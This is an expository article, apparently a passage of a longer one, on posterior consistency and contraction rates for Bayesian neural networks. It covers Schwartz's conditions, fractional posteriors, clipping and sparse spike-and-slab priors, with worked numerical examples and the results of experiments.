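# Posterior consistency of Bayesian neural networks: what contraction results show about generalisation in over-parameterised models

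## What it means for a posterior to find the true function

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fitted value for each. The modeller starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with data by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior, a distribution over weights and therefore over the functions the network can compute. Researchers have worked with such models since the early 1990s, largely because a posterior gives a range of predictions, and so a measure of uncertainty, while ordinary training gives only one prediction.

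A posterior can follow exactly from Bayes' rule and still concentrate around the wrong function. Suppose that one fixed function generated the data, up to random noise. Posterior consistency means that the posterior concentrates around that function as the data accumulate, and the contraction rate is how fast it does so. Both matter more than usual for neural networks, because many of them have more weights than data points and could reproduce the noise in the data exactly.

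### The network, the data and the posterior

A network with one hidden layer of k units and d inputs computes

f(x) = b₀ + Σⱼ bⱼ ψ(cⱼ₀ + Σₕ cⱼₕ xₕ),

where j runs over the units and h over the inputs. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed activation function ψ. Older work takes ψ to be a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve; newer work mostly uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(t, 0). The numbers b and c, constants included, are the weights. A deep network repeats the operation, feeding the outputs of one layer into the next. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, count its weights as T = Σₗ (rₗ₋₁ + 1) rₗ, where rₗ is the number of units in layer l. With ten inputs, two hidden layers of 325 units each and one output, T comes to 109,851.

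The data are n pairs of inputs and responses that follow the regression model

Yᵢ = f0(Xᵢ) + ξᵢ,

in which f0 is the true function and the ξᵢ are independent normal errors, here with variance one. The true function need not be a network. One hidden layer with enough sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so a large enough network can at least come near it. If Π denotes the prior on functions that the prior on weights induces, the posterior probability of a set A of functions is

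Π(A | data) = ∫_A L(f) dΠ(f) / ∫ L(f) dΠ(f), with L(f) = exp(−½ Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))²).

The likelihood L rewards functions that pass close to the responses, and the prior decides how much each function counts before any data arrive.

### Consistency, rates and the best rate possible

The posterior is consistent at f0 if, for every fixed radius, the posterior probability of the functions farther than that from f0 tends to zero as n grows. A contraction rate lets the radius shrink with n. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, use the standard form: the posterior contracts at rate εₙ if

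Π(f : ‖f − f0‖ₙ > Mₙ εₙ | data) → 0

in probability, for every sequence Mₙ that tends to infinity, however slowly. Here ‖f − f0‖ₙ is the root mean squared difference between the two functions at the n training inputs. Both definitions hold a Bayesian procedure to a frequentist standard, since f0 stays fixed while the data vary. They cover the spread of the posterior as well as its centre. And they concern functions only, because different settings of the weights can compute the same function.

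How small can εₙ be? That depends on how rough f0 may be. The usual yardstick is the Hölder index β. For β up to one, a function has smoothness β if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y| to the power β; larger values of β require bounded derivatives. Over functions of d inputs with smoothness β, no method can guarantee a root mean squared error of smaller order than the minimax rate

n^(−β/(2β+d)).

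Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, include a short proof that no method can achieve a faster rate than n^(−β/(2β+d)). They divide the unit cube into cells of side h. In each cell, the true function is either zero or has a bump of height about h^β, the tallest that its smoothness permits. A cell contains about n h^d data points, so the evidence for its bump is of order n h^d × h^(2β). When that product is below a small constant, no method can reliably tell whether the bump is there. The critical cell size is therefore of order h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and the undetected bumps leave an error of order h^β, which gives the rate.

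The contraction rate slows sharply as the input dimension d grows. For β = 1 and n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the rate is about 0.046 with one input, and halving the error takes eight times as much data. With ten inputs, the rate is about 0.46, and halving the error takes 4,096 times as much. A posterior that matches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors is called near-minimax, and it is called adaptive if it does so without β being specified in advance.

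A network is over-parameterised if it has more weights than data points, and over-wide if it has more units than the width that gives the best rate, which can be small. For one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, Nguyen and colleagues use a width of order (n/log n)^(d/(2β+d)). With one input, β = 1 and n = 10,000, that is about ten units, or thirty weights, ignoring constants. A network of 1,000 units is about a hundred times that width, but its 3,000 weights are still fewer than a third of the number of data points. A theorem that holds for over-wide networks may therefore not cover over-parameterised ones.

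### How a posterior can miss the truth

The oldest general result is Joseph Doob's, from 1949. If the true parameter is drawn at random from the prior, then under very mild conditions the posterior concentrates at it with probability one. The theorem covers almost every truth under the prior, so consistency can still fail on a set of truths to which the prior gives probability zero. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, repeats an extreme illustration in which the prior puts all its probability on one point. This prior satisfies the theorem, but consistency fails at every other point. The theorem also does not identify the exceptional set, so, as *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) points out, one cannot check whether a given truth belongs to it.

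The exceptional set is usually small enough to ignore when there are finitely many parameters, but it can be very large for priors on whole functions or distributions. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, credits the first examples of unexpected inconsistency to Lorraine Schwartz and says that a simple counterexample by David Freedman brought the problem wide attention. According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*, Freedman also found that when the observations can take only finitely many values, the posterior is consistent exactly at the truths in the support of the prior, meaning those with positive prior probability in every neighbourhood. This is no longer guaranteed when the observations can take infinitely many values.

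Diaconis and Freedman gave the best-known counterexamples to posterior consistency in 1986. In their location models, each observation is an unknown centre plus an error whose distribution is also unknown, and the posterior can fail to settle on the true centre under priors that look reasonable. Many statisticians concluded that inconsistency occurs only under contrived priors.

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives a realistic case, which Linero reports having met as a reviewer. The data come from an unknown continuous distribution P0. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a random distribution centred on a guess H, with a number α that sets how many observations the guess counts for. An analyst who is unsure how far to trust H puts a prior on α. Draws from the Dirichlet process can come arbitrarily close to any distribution, so in that sense the prior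 excludes nothing. But every draw is discrete, so data generated from it should contain repeated values, with fewer repeats the larger α is. Continuous data contain no repeats, which is evidence for a large α, and a large α pulls the posterior towards H.

The posterior's limit depends on the tail of the prior on α. Under a half-normal prior the posterior converges to the true distribution, P0. Under a half-Cauchy prior it converges to the initial guess, H, whatever the data. Under an exponential prior it converges to a mixture of the two. If the exponential prior has rate one, the weights given by Linero's equation are about 32% on H and 68% on P0.

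Schwartz found the repair in 1965. The prior must give positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the truth, that is, to {P : KL(P0‖P) < ε} for every ε > 0, where

KL(P0‖P) = ∫ log(dP0/dP) dP0.

This divergence is very large when a candidate P gives almost no probability to places where data from P0 fall. Linero's prior fails Schwartz's condition because a discrete P has no density ratio with a continuous P0. In the regression model with unit noise, the divergence is half the mean squared difference between f and f0, so the condition requires the prior to give positive probability to networks within any mean squared distance of the true function, however small.

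Schwartz's theorem has a testing requirement as well. There must be statistical tests that can tell the truth from everything outside the neighbourhood in question. Such tests always exist for weak neighbourhoods, which compare only averages of smooth functions. They need not exist for finer ones, such as those of the Hellinger distance,

h²(p, q) = ½ ∫ (√p − √q)²,

which compares two densities point by point. A known example exploits the gap. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, describe a prior that satisfies Schwartz's condition and whose posterior nevertheless tends to put all its mass at Hellinger distance √(2 − √2) from the truth, on a version of the scale without the factor ½, where the maximum is √2. A density on the unit interval that equals 2 on half of it and 0 on the other half lies exactly that far from the uniform density. If the half consists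 of enough tiny pieces, it can contain every data point, and the likelihood is then 2ⁿ times that of the uniform truth.

This is a pure case of overfitting. According to *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025), it is the only known example of Hellinger inconsistency under Schwartz's condition, and any other would have to arise through a similar mechanism, with the posterior persistently concentrating on densities with exponentially high likelihood ratios. The example still matters for neural networks because large networks can easily interpolate data, so the theory needs some control of complexity.

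### Three conditions for a contraction rate

Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart used these ideas to derive contraction rates in 2000, and Ghosal and van der Vaart extended the method in 2007 to data that are not identically distributed, such as regression with fixed inputs. Most theorems on Bayesian neural networks rely on their conditions. In the version Polson and Ročková use, Fₙ is a sieve, a subset of the functions that may grow with n, and c is a constant greater than 2.

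- Prior mass: Π(‖f − f0‖ₙ ≤ εₙ) ≥ exp(−c n εₙ²).
- Sieve: Π(f outside Fₙ) is of smaller order than exp(−(c + 2) n εₙ²).
- Covering: for every ε > εₙ, log N(ε/36) ≤ n εₙ², where N(r) is the least number of balls of radius r that cover the functions in Fₙ within ε of f0.

Let R(f) = L(f)/L(f0) be the likelihood ratio. The posterior probability of the functions far from f0 is the integral of R over those functions, weighted by the prior, divided by the same integral over all functions. The proof has to show that the numerator is much smaller than the denominator.

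The prior mass condition bounds the denominator from below. A function within εₙ of the truth has a log-likelihood only about n εₙ² lower than the truth's, and the prior gives such functions probability at least exp(−c n εₙ²). With high probability, the denominator is therefore at least about exp(−(c + 2) n εₙ²).

The sieve condition ensures that functions outside the sieve receive negligible posterior probability. For any f, R(f) averages to one over data sets generated by f0, so the expected contribution of these functions to the numerator is at most their prior probability. By assumption, that probability is negligible compared with the denominator.

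For each small ball of functions in the sieve at distance ε from f0, there is a test that distinguishes f0 from the ball, with error probabilities exponentially small in n ε². One test per ball is enough, and their error probabilities add up. The covering condition allows no more than about exp(n εₙ²) balls, which keeps the total small. On data sets where every test is correct, the numerator is small too.

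The sieve appears only in the proof, so running the method does not require constructing it. *Bayesian model selection consistency and oracle inequality with intractable marginal likelihood* (2017) describes it as the effective support of the prior at sample size n. The sieve still limits which priors the theorem admits, since the prior must leave exponentially little probability outside a set of moderate size. The conditions are also in tension, because larger networks come closer to f0, which helps with prior mass, but take more balls to cover.

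The general prior mass condition bounds both the mean and the second moment of the log-likelihood ratio. *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* (Kleijn and Zhao, 2013) shows that bounding the mean is enough under a mild integrability condition, and gives a simple model for heavy-tailed data in which no prior can meet the original condition. With normal noise and bounded functions, both moments are at most a multiple of the squared distance, so the distinction no longer matters.

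### Why a fractional posterior needs only prior mass

A fractional posterior replaces the likelihood L(f) with L(f)^η for some η between 0 and 1. In the regression model, this is the ordinary posterior with an assumed noise variance of 1/η instead of 1, which is 11% larger at η = 0.9. Even a change this small removes two of the three conditions for contraction.

The reason is a single calculation. For any function f, the average of the fractional likelihood ratio over data sets from f0 is

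E R(f)^η = exp(−(1 − η) n D(f, f0)),

where D is the Rényi divergence of order η. Between two densities it is D(p, q) = log(∫ p^η q^(1−η)) / (η − 1), and in the regression model it becomes

D(f, f0) = −(1/(1 − η)) log E exp(−η(1 − η)(f(X) − f0(X))²/2),

with the average running over the inputs X. A wrong function thus has an exponentially small fractional likelihood ratio on average, and one can simply integrate over all wrong functions with the prior as weight. It makes no difference how many there are. At η = 1 the average is one for every f and the argument gives nothing.

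Suppose that f misses f0 by exactly 1 at each of 100 training inputs. The ordinary likelihood ratio is typically around exp(−50), but its average is still one because very rare draws of the noise favour f. Raising the ratio to the power η = ½ reduces the average to exp(−12.5), about four in a million. In a rich class, some wrong function will match whatever noise occurred, and the sieve and covering conditions control this risk. A power below one reduces the contribution of each chance match, which limits their total.

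Nguyen and colleagues assume only that the prior gives probability at least exp(−c₀ n εₙ²) to functions within εₙ of f0 everywhere. They restrict the denominator to those functions, where the average log-likelihood ratio is a normal variable with mean at least −n εₙ²/2 and variance at most n εₙ². The denominator is then at least exp(−(c₀ + η) n εₙ²), except with probability exp(−n εₙ²/8). The expected numerator over functions with D(f, f0) > J εₙ² is at most exp(−(1 − η) J n εₙ²). Any J above (c₀ + η)/(1 − η) therefore makes the ratio of numerator to denominator vanish.

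The drawback is that this threshold grows without limit as η approaches one. With c₀ = 1, it is 3 at η = ½ and 19 at η = 0.9. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove a general version, in which the rate is worse by a factor of 1/(1 − η) where the ordinary posterior also contracts. Their result allows priors with heavy tails, which the sieve condition essentially rules out. For the earlier overfitting example, they obtain contraction at the rate n^(−1/3), up to that factor, although the ordinary posterior is inconsistent. The idea predates their work, and *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) credits consistency to Stephen Walker and Nils Hjort in 2001 and rates to Tong Zhang in 2006.

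Results of this kind do not carry over to the ordinary posterior. For any fixed data set, the fractional posterior converges to the ordinary one as η tends to one, but the bound diverges in the same limit. A theorem for η = 0.99 therefore does not cover the ordinary posterior, however similar the two distributions may look in practice.

### Distances, and the need for clipping

Fractional posteriors contract in Rényi divergence, while the older theory uses Hellinger distance by default. The two are closely related, since the Rényi divergence of order ½ is at least 2h², where h is the Hellinger distance, and the divergences of any two orders strictly between 0 and 1 bound each other up to constants. For prediction, the relevant measure is the mean squared difference, E(f(X) − f0(X))², and closeness in Rényi divergence or Hellinger distance does not imply that it is small. *Bayesian L1/2 regression*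 (2021) has the same problem for linear models and needs an extra step to turn closeness in a divergence into closeness of the parameters.

Once an error is large, making it larger barely changes the Hellinger and Rényi distances. Let f equal f0 except on a region containing 0.1% of the inputs, where it is off by 100. The Rényi divergence of order ½ is about 0.002, and it would be about the same if the error were a million. The mean squared difference, by contrast, is 0.001 × 100² = 10.

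Clipping fixes this. One cuts the output of each network off at a bound b, so that values above b become b and values below −b become −b. If f0 itself stays between −b and b, Nguyen and colleagues show that the squared error of the clipped function is at most K times D(f, f0), with

K = 4(1 − η)b² / (1 − exp(−2η(1 − η)b²)).

For η = ½ and b = 2, K ≈ 9.25. In the example above, the clipped function is off by at most 4 on the bad region, so its squared error is at most 0.016, and the bound gives 0.0185.

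Kong and Kim build the clipping into the model, using a bound on the true function that the analyst must know beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the bound by dividing the input space into cubes, averaging the responses in each, and taking the largest absolute average plus 2. Clipping is a small change to a ReLU network because it is itself a ReLU layer. Some priors need it. If the weights have Cauchy priors, a hidden unit can be inactive at every training input and active elsewhere. The data then give no information about its output weight, and the posterior mean of the function does not exist at inputs where the unit is active. It is an open question whether the unclipped posterior contracts in squared error under their priors.

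The norm ‖f − f0‖ₙ measures error only at the training inputs, so a statement about test error requires E(f(X) − f0(X))², which averages the squared error over new inputs from the same source.

### The weight budget

The prior mass condition puts a price on every weight. Suppose that one particular setting of T weights computes a function close to f0, and that each weight must be right to within δ for the function to stay close. If the prior on each weight is uniform on [−1, 1], the chance that one weight lands within δ of its target is δ, and the chance that all of them do is δ^T = exp(−T log(1/δ)). The prior mass condition then requires, up to a constant,

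T log(1/δ) ≤ n ε².

The covering condition leads to the same inequality, since it takes about (1/δ)^T boxes of half-width δ to fill the cube of weights. The inequality therefore comes from two conditions for an ordinary posterior but only one for a fractional posterior.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 1/n, each weight contributes log(10,000) ≈ 9.2. The smallest allowed ε² is then as follows.

| Weights T | Cost T log(1/δ) | Smallest ε² |
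|---|---|---|
| 100 | 921 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 9,210 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 92,100 | 9.2 |
| 110,000 | 1,013,000 | about 100 |

The noise has variance one. If the true function lies between −1 and 1, the constant prediction zero has squared error at most one, so a guarantee of 0.92 is nearly worthless and a guarantee of 100 is worthless. The earlier example network, with two layers of 325 units, falls in the last row. Once T reaches n, the guarantee is no better than log(1/δ), which exceeds one for any useful precision. This calculation therefore gives no meaningful rate for any over-parameterised network.

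The exact choice of δ matters little. Nguyen and colleagues show for one-hidden-layer networks that moving every weight by δ changes the output by at most a multiple of δ times the sum of the width and the absolute output weights. Some power of 1/n is therefore small enough for δ, and going from 1/n to 1/n² only roughly doubles the negative log of the prior probability that all T weights land within δ of their targets. Other priors change how much each weight adds to this quantity, particularly when the target weights are large, but it still grows with T as long as every weight has a target.

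The same accounting explains where the near-minimax rate comes from. Approximating a function of smoothness β to within ε takes a one-hidden-layer network with about ε^(−d/β) units. If the cost of order ε^(−d/β) log n has to equal n ε², then

ε = (log n / n)^(β/(2β+d)),

which is the minimax rate apart from the logarithm. The logarithm is the charge for precision. Whether it is necessary is unclear, and Nguyen and colleagues do not argue that it is.

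The budget counts only the prior probability around a single setting of the weights, so when many settings give the same function it underestimates the prior probability near that function, possibly by a great deal. It can therefore show that a method of proof fails for an over-parameterised network, but not that the posterior fails to find the true function.

### Consistency for networks of growing width

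Lee proved the first consistency theorem for Bayesian neural networks in 2000, before the work on their contraction rates. *Consistency of Posterior Distributions for Neural Networks* shows that the posterior of a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units is consistent when the number of units grows with the sample size. The theorem also covers the case in which the number of units is unknown and has a prior.

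Lee's proof turns regression into density estimation. A regression function, together with the noise, determines a joint density for inputs and responses, so a posterior on networks is also a posterior on densities. *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, 1999) gives two sufficient conditions for Hellinger consistency of a posterior on densities: positive prior probability on every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the truth, and little prior probability near very rough densities. Lee obtains the first from the approximation theorems for sigmoid networks. For the second, the proof bounds the bracketing entropy, the logarithm of the number of pairs of functions needed to sandwich every density in the sieve between a lower and an upper one. This gives Hellinger consistency for the densities, and a last step derives consistency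 for the regression function.

Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2020), in *Quantile Regression Neural Networks*, extend the approach to networks that estimate a quantile of the response instead of its mean. They get consistency even though their model deliberately uses the wrong error distribution. The weights have no unique true value, because exchanging hidden units leaves the output unchanged, but Jantre and colleagues argue that this does not matter for prediction, since a proper prior still gives a proper posterior.

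Lee's theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't show how much data a network of a given size needs. It allows the width to tend to infinity, but only slowly enough that the weights remain fewer than the data points. This is because the proof requires the bracketing entropy of a sieve of networks to stay below a small multiple of n, and this entropy increases at least in proportion to the number of weights.

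## Sparse networks, with most weights at or near zero

Every weight that has to land near a particular value counts against the weight budget. A prior that sets most weights to exactly zero uses much less of the budget, because only the few active weights still need precise values. Polson and Ročková's 2018 theorem applies this idea to deep ReLU networks, which may have more weights than data points as long as most of those weights are zero.

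### The spike-and-slab theorem

Let T be the number of weights in the network and r the number that may differ from zero. The prior gives equal probability to every choice of r positions out of T. It draws the weights at those positions uniformly from [−1, 1] (the slab) and sets the rest to exactly zero (the spike). Dropout, a common training method, also switches off parts of a network at random, but it averages over the resulting patterns equally, whereas the posterior weighs each pattern by its probability given the data.

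The true function must have a smoothness β below the number of inputs d, and it must stay within a known bound F. The networks stay within the same bound, and d does not grow with n. The size of the network depends on a number N of order n^(d/(2β+d))/log n:

- The number of hidden layers is 8 + (⌊log₂ n⌋ + 5)(1 + ⌈log₂ d⌉).
- Each hidden layer has 12dN units.
- The number of active weights r is at most 94 d² (β+1)^(2d) N, multiplied by the number of hidden layers plus ⌈log₂ d⌉.

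Under these choices the posterior contracts at the near-minimax rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) (log n)^κ for any κ above 1, with distance measured as the root mean squared difference at the training inputs.

The total number of weights, T, grows much faster than the number of active weights, r. With ten inputs and β = 1, T grows like n^(5/3), up to a logarithm, while r grows like n^(5/6). T outgrows n whenever d > 2β, so the theorem covers over-parameterised networks. But r always grows more slowly than n, so there are eventually fewer active weights than data points.

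### How the proof spends its budget

The proof starts from a lemma by the statistician Johannes Schmidt-Hieber, who showed in 2017 that sparse ReLU networks approximate smooth functions well. The construction lays a grid over the input cube and approximates f0 near each grid point by a Taylor polynomial. Evaluating polynomials requires multiplication, which ReLU units can do only approximately, and each extra layer halves the bound on the error. About log₂ n layers bring it down to order 1/n. The whole network then differs from f0 by at most

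(2K + 1) 3^(d+1) N/n + K 2^β N^(−β/d)

at any input, where K is the Hölder norm of f0, a measure of the size of the function and its derivatives. The first term comes from the multiplications and the second from the grid.

The prior also has to give enough probability to networks close to this one. The negative log of that probability, which counts against the weight budget, has two parts. The first comes from choosing the pattern of active weights. All patterns are equally likely, so the right one contributes at most r log T. For 100 active weights out of two million, the contribution is about 1,090, or 11 per active weight. By comparison, requiring all two million weights to land within 1/n of a target would contribute about 18 million at n = 10,000.

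The other part comes from the precision of the active weights, and it grows with depth. In the worst case, a small error in an early layer grows by a factor of about the width at every later layer. The proof therefore requires each active weight to be accurate to within εₙ divided by the product of all the layer widths and by another, smaller factor. In a network with 44 hidden layers of 240 units, that tolerance is less than 10^(−100), and each active weight adds about 250 to the total, compared with 9.2 at a precision of 1/n. Since both the depth and the logarithm of the width grow like log n, the total is of order n^(d/(2β+d)) (log n)². Setting this equal to n εₙ² gives the rate, with κ = 1 as the borderline.

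The covering condition gives the same sum, because the number of balls also has one factor for the pattern and one for the precision. The sieve condition holds automatically in this version, because the analyst fixes N and r in advance and the sieve is the whole class.

The constants are large enough to matter. With n = 10,000, d = 2, β = 1 and N = 10, which is what the formula for N gives if its constant is one, the network has 44 hidden layers of 240 units and about 2.49 million weights. The lemma's limit on active weights is higher, at 2.71 million, so the network need not be sparse. The rate is above 0.1 log n ≈ 0.92, which is about as large as the noise. Better approximation results might lower these constants, but as it stands the theorem is informative only for very large n.

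### Adaptation, and why large networks drop out

The depth in the theorem does not depend on β, but N and r do, and β is unknown in practice. Polson and Ročková therefore put priors on N and r. N follows a Poisson distribution with zero excluded, and the probability of r active weights is proportional to exp(−λr) for some constant λ.

The sieve now consists of the networks with N up to order n εₙ²/log n and r up to order n εₙ². The prior probability beyond these limits is exponentially small in n εₙ², and raising the limits makes the constant in the exponent as large as the proof requires. The right values of N and r have prior probability at least exp(−D n εₙ²) for some constant D, so not knowing them increases the exponent in the lower bound on prior probability near the true function only by a constant factor. The posterior contracts at the same rate as before for every β below d, without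 the analyst specifying β.

As a corollary, the posterior probability that N or r exceeds the sieve's limits tends to zero. Polson and Ročková describe this as the posterior not overfitting. It follows from the sieve condition, under which the prior probability of larger networks is so small that the data cannot outweigh it. The limits include constants and powers of log n, so the posterior may still favour networks several times larger than necessary.

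Polson and Ročková illustrate the case for depth with a small non-Bayesian experiment on a single function, a polynomial in two variables chosen because it suits deep networks. They trained two ReLU networks by gradient descent on a grid of 40,401 points. The network with 11 layers and 39 units reached a validation error of 0.011, against 0.09 for the network with a single layer of 2,048 units.

### A narrow and a wide Gaussian

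Polson and Ročková need exact zeros, ReLU units and a fixed number of inputs. Sun, Song and Liang (2021), in *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning*, relax all three. Their prior gives each weight the density

λ N(0, σ₁²) + (1 − λ) N(0, σ₀²),

with σ₀ very small and λ close to zero. Most weights come from the narrow Gaussian and are nearly zero, and a few come from the wide one. As σ₀ tends to zero, the prior becomes a spike-and-slab prior. The theorem allows sigmoid, tanh and ReLU units, and it covers classification as well as regression.

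Let H be the number of layers of weights, so that a network with two hidden layers has H = 3. Let L be the width of the widest hidden layer and p the number of inputs, which may now grow with n, even exponentially. Sun and colleagues assume that some sparse network with r active weights and s active inputs comes within a distance ϖ of the true function, and that none of its weights exceeds a bound E, which may grow like a power of n. The posterior then contracts in Hellinger distance at a rate εₙ whose square is of order

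ϖ² + [r H log n + r log L + s log p]/n.

The first part is the error of the best sparse network, and the second is the error added by having to learn that network from data. Increasing r reduces the first and raises the second.

Suppose n = 10,000, r = 100, H = 3, L = 1,000, s = 10 and p = 1,000. The three terms in the bracket are 2,763, 691 and 69, and their sum divided by n is about 0.35. With both hidden layers at full width, the network has 2,003,001 weights, about two hundred for every data point. Making the layers ten times wider raises the number of weights to 110 million. The sum divided by n rises only to 0.38, because the total size enters through logarithms. Doubling r to 200 at the original width raises it to 0.70.

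The three parameters of the prior have to meet the following conditions. The last column sets E, σ₁ and all unspecified constants to one.

| Parameter | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ, the share of wide weights | at most of order 1/(T (n^H L p)^τ) for some τ > 0 | below 5 × 10^(−7) |
| σ₁, the wide scale | at least of order E/√(H log n + log L), at most a power of n | at least 0.17 |
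| σ₀, the narrow scale | at most of order 1/(√n T M^H), where M is the larger of n^(3/2) σ₁/H and nE/H | about 10^(−25) |

The wide Gaussian must be wide enough to cover the weights of the sparse network. The narrow one must be narrow enough that all two million inactive weights together barely change the output, even after the later layers magnify their effect. The condition on λ keeps large sets of active weights improbable. It is severe, since the expected number of active weights under the prior, λT, is less than one and tends to zero as n grows.

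The figure of 0.35 is not a guarantee, because it leaves out unknown constants and the approximation error. The theorem also concerns only networks at a Hellinger distance of more than 4εₙ from the truth. Here 4εₙ is 2.4, but the largest possible distance on the scale that Sun and colleagues use is √2, or about 1.4. Even with every constant equal to one and no approximation error, the theorem is informative only from about 31,000 data points. The formula does show how the error grows with each quantity, and the logarithms mean that it grows slowly with network width.

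The guarantee is weaker for test error. To convert Hellinger distance into mean squared error for regression, Sun and colleagues assume that activations lie between −1 and 1, which excludes ReLU, and that the output weights are bounded by B. Their bound on the squared error is then of order εₙ² L² B². The width L, which earlier appeared only in a logarithm, is now squared, so a width of 1,000 multiplies the bound by a million. The factor L²B² arises because the output can be as large as about LB, and clipping the output at a fixed bound would remove it.

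### An experiment with 2,000 inputs

Sun and colleagues tested their method on simulated data from the model

y = 5x₂/(1 + x₁²) + 5 sin(x₃x₄) + 2x₅ + noise,

with noise of variance one. They supplied 2,000 inputs, of which 1,995 had no effect, and gave every pair of inputs a correlation of about 0.5. Each of ten data sets had 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. The network had three hidden layers of 6, 4 and 3 units and 12,053 weights, slightly more than the number of training examples. The competitors were Spinn, which penalises the weights on the inputs, dynamic pruning, which removes small weights during training, and dropout.

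| Method | Inputs selected, tanh units | Test error, tanh units | Test error, ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 5.0 | 2.44 | 2.78 |
| Spinn | 36.1 | 3.25 | 4.35 |
| Dynamic pruning | 55.6 | 3.23 | 6.25 |
| Dropout | none removed | 13.57 | 18.63 |

Their method picked exactly the five relevant inputs in every data set. The noise has variance one, so no method could achieve an error below about 1, and even the best result was about 1.4 above that.

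The experiment supports using sparsity for prediction when few inputs matter, but it is weak evidence for the theorem. To save time, Sun and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to look for a peak of the posterior instead of sampling from the whole distribution. They also set σ₀ to 0.0001, whereas the theorem would require about 10^(−20) for this network if the constants and E equal one. They set σ₁ to 0.01, which is smaller than the theory suggests, because in their experience large weights harm generalisation.

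### Finding the true connections

A posterior on sparse networks also gives information about which connections are active. Sun and colleagues compute the posterior probability that each connection belongs to the wide Gaussian, and keep the connections for which it exceeds one half. Under the conditions of their contraction theorem and one further condition, the probability that this procedure selects exactly the true connections tends to one.

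The "true" network needs a definition, because f0 need not be a network. Sun and colleagues define it as the sparsest network, within the size limits, that comes within ϖ of f0. They treat networks as the same if they differ only by exchanging hidden units, flipping the signs of the weights around a tanh unit, or rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit, since these changes leave the output the same.

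The extra condition, identifiability, requires that, under the posterior, networks that predict almost the same as the true one also have its connections, apart from reordering or rescaling. This is a strong requirement, because one ReLU unit with output weight 2 computes the same function as two copies of it with output weight 1 each, and no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. The sparse prior favours the single unit, which helps, but Sun and colleagues assume the condition rather than derive it from the prior. They also leave open whether the inputs that the true network uses are the ones that f0 depends on.

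In a test where the true function was a small tanh network with five relevant inputs out of 1,000, the method found every true connection in all ten data sets, but 38% of the connections it first selected were false. A second round of selection after retraining reduced this to 15%, about 1.5 false connections per data set. Spinn missed 26% of the true connections.

Sun, Xiong and Liang (2021), in *Sparse Deep Learning*, go further and show that the active weights and the network's prediction at a given input have approximately normal posteriors. This would justify prediction intervals, but it holds only for extremely sparse networks. One condition is that a tolerance for the weights must be at least of order r/√n and at most of order (nr)^(−1/3), which is possible only if r is at most of order n^(1/8). That is about 3 when n = 10,000 and 10 when n = 100 million.

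### Rougher functions and hidden structure

The Hölder condition limits a function's roughness at every point, so a function with even one jump fails it. Besov spaces measure roughness in a more averaged way and can include functions with jumps. *Asymptotic Properties for Bayesian Neural Network in Besov Space* (Lee and Lee, 2022) extends both of Polson and Ročková's theorems to these spaces, at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)) (log n)^(3/2), where β is now the Besov smoothness. The extension matters because linear methods, such as kernel regression, provably cannot reach the best rate on some Besov spaces whose functions can be much rougher in some places than in others.

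They also replace the exact zeros with a continuous prior and find that it needs enough probability very close to zero, and tails thick enough to reach the weights of a good approximating network but thin enough that huge weights remain improbable.

Lee and Lee then calculate what their theory prescribes for specific functions. One example is the Cantor function, a continuous function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 although it is flat almost everywhere. For n = 10,000, the network has 45 hidden layers of 2,950 units, or about 380 million weights. The prior makes about 6.5 million of these active, which is hundreds for every data point. The narrow Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 10^(−283). Across their examples, this standard deviation ranges from about 10^(−171) to 10^(−283), which they concede is indistinguishable from zero in practice. They add that much smaller networks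 approximate the same functions well enough.

A different extension attacks the dependence on the number of inputs. Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, let the smoothness differ between directions. If it is βⱼ in direction j, define β̃ by

1/β̃ = Σⱼ 1/βⱼ.

The rate is then n^(−β̃/(2β̃+1)), up to a factor (log n)^(3/2). Suppose a function of ten inputs has smoothness 1 in two directions and 8 in the other eight. Then β̃ = 1/3 and the rate is n^(−1/5), the same as for a function of three inputs with smoothness 1 throughout. At n = 10,000, ignoring logarithms and constants, this rate is 0.16, compared with 0.46 if the smoothness were 1 in all ten directions. Lee and colleagues call this number, three, the intrinsic dimension.

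Their theorem also covers functions built in stages, where each stage depends on only a few of the previous outputs. For instance, the posterior contracts around a sum of ten one-variable functions at the rate of a one-input problem. In both cases the posterior adapts, so the analyst doesn't need to know which directions are smooth or how the stages fit together. Schmidt-Hieber and others had proved similar rates for fitted networks, but those proofs require an architecture tuned to the unknown structure. Lee and colleagues clip the networks at a known bound and measure the error at new inputs, so their rates apply directly to test error. They also allow Gaussian slabs and an unknown noise variance within a known range.

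### Removing whole units, and a prior without a spike

Zeroing individual weights saves storage, but the weight matrices keep their dimensions and the computation may be no faster. Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2021), in *Layer Adaptive Node Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore switch off whole units. One random indicator per unit determines whether all its incoming weights are zero or come from a Gaussian, and each layer has its own inclusion probability. Their theorem concerns a variational approximation to the posterior and drops the assumptions of equal layer widths and a known bound on the weights.

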